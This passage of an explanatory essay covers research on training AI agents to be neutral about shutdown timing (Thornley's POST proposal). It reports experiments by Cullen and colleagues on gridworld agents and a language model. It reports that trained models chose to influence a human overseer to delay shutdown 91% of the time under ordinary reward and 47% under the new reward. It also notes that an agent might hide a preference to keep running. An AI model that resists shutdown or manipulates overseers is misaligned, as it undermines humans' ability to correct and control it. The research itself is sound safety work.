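Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The current run is number i, and a is the number of earlier runs of the same length. There are k possible lengths, and λ is a constant below 1, set to 0.9 for these agents.

Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer run, since taking the 2 in a short run and the 4 in a long one both count as 1. The power of λ penalises repetition. If the agent has pressed the button in each of the first ten runs, pressing it again multiplies its reward by 0.59, while leaving it alone multiplies the reward by 1.69. The agent can't remember earlier runs, so it can't alternate. Thornley and colleagues had proved that the best policy is to choose between the lengths at random with equal probability and then collect as much as possible.

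Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses both equally often. An agent that chose one length 21% of the time would score about 0.75. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. They trained agents on 976 boards with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of boards with five possible answers.

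| Agent | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.67 | 0 |
| PPO | New | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0 |
| A2C | New | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Language model | Ordinary | 1.00 | 0 |
| Language model | New | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Gridworld agents trained with the new reward were more useful than ordinary agents on unfamiliar boards, but less useful on the training boards. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training boards. In 1,000 test questions, the language model pressed the button and took the larger coin 436 times, and took the smaller coin without pressing the button the other 564 times. These questions differed from the training questions mainly in the coins' values, so they only mildly test whether the behaviour generalises. The language model took much longer to become fully useful under the new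 reward.

This measure of usefulness leaves out the loss from shorter runs. On the board with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that chooses evenly between shorter and longer runs collects 3 on average and gets the maximum score, while the ordinary agent collects 4. The scores therefore can't be used to answer Thorstad's complaint that such designs reduce performance too much. Cullen and colleagues chose the measure because counting all the coins would reward a preference for longer runs. Thornley's argument that his agents will be useful depends on how they behave under Neutrality+, which these experiments did not measure.

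The experiments also reward the agent for pressing the delay button about half the time. Thornley's theory predicts that the same agent, when choosing between uncertain lengths, will never accept less reward at each length to delay shutdown. Cullen and colleagues ran a first test of this with 100 questions in which the language model could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer offered a higher expected reward but reduced oversight, while the alternative gave more reward at each length. The model trained with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the one trained with the new reward did so 47% of the time. An agent that satisfied Neutrality would never do so. A model that had learned only to pick at random between two options would score about 50%, so the improvement may have little to do with the theory.

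Thornley hopes that POST will be easier to train reliably than good values, because it is a simple condition and a trainer can easily see how long each run lasts. Cullen and colleagues have not tested this yet. The reward scheme also gives a reason to choose at random to any agent that wants a high total reward, even one that would rather keep running. By Thornley's behavioural definition, such an agent has no preference during training about how long it runs, but it might show one as soon as choosing at random stopped increasing its reward.
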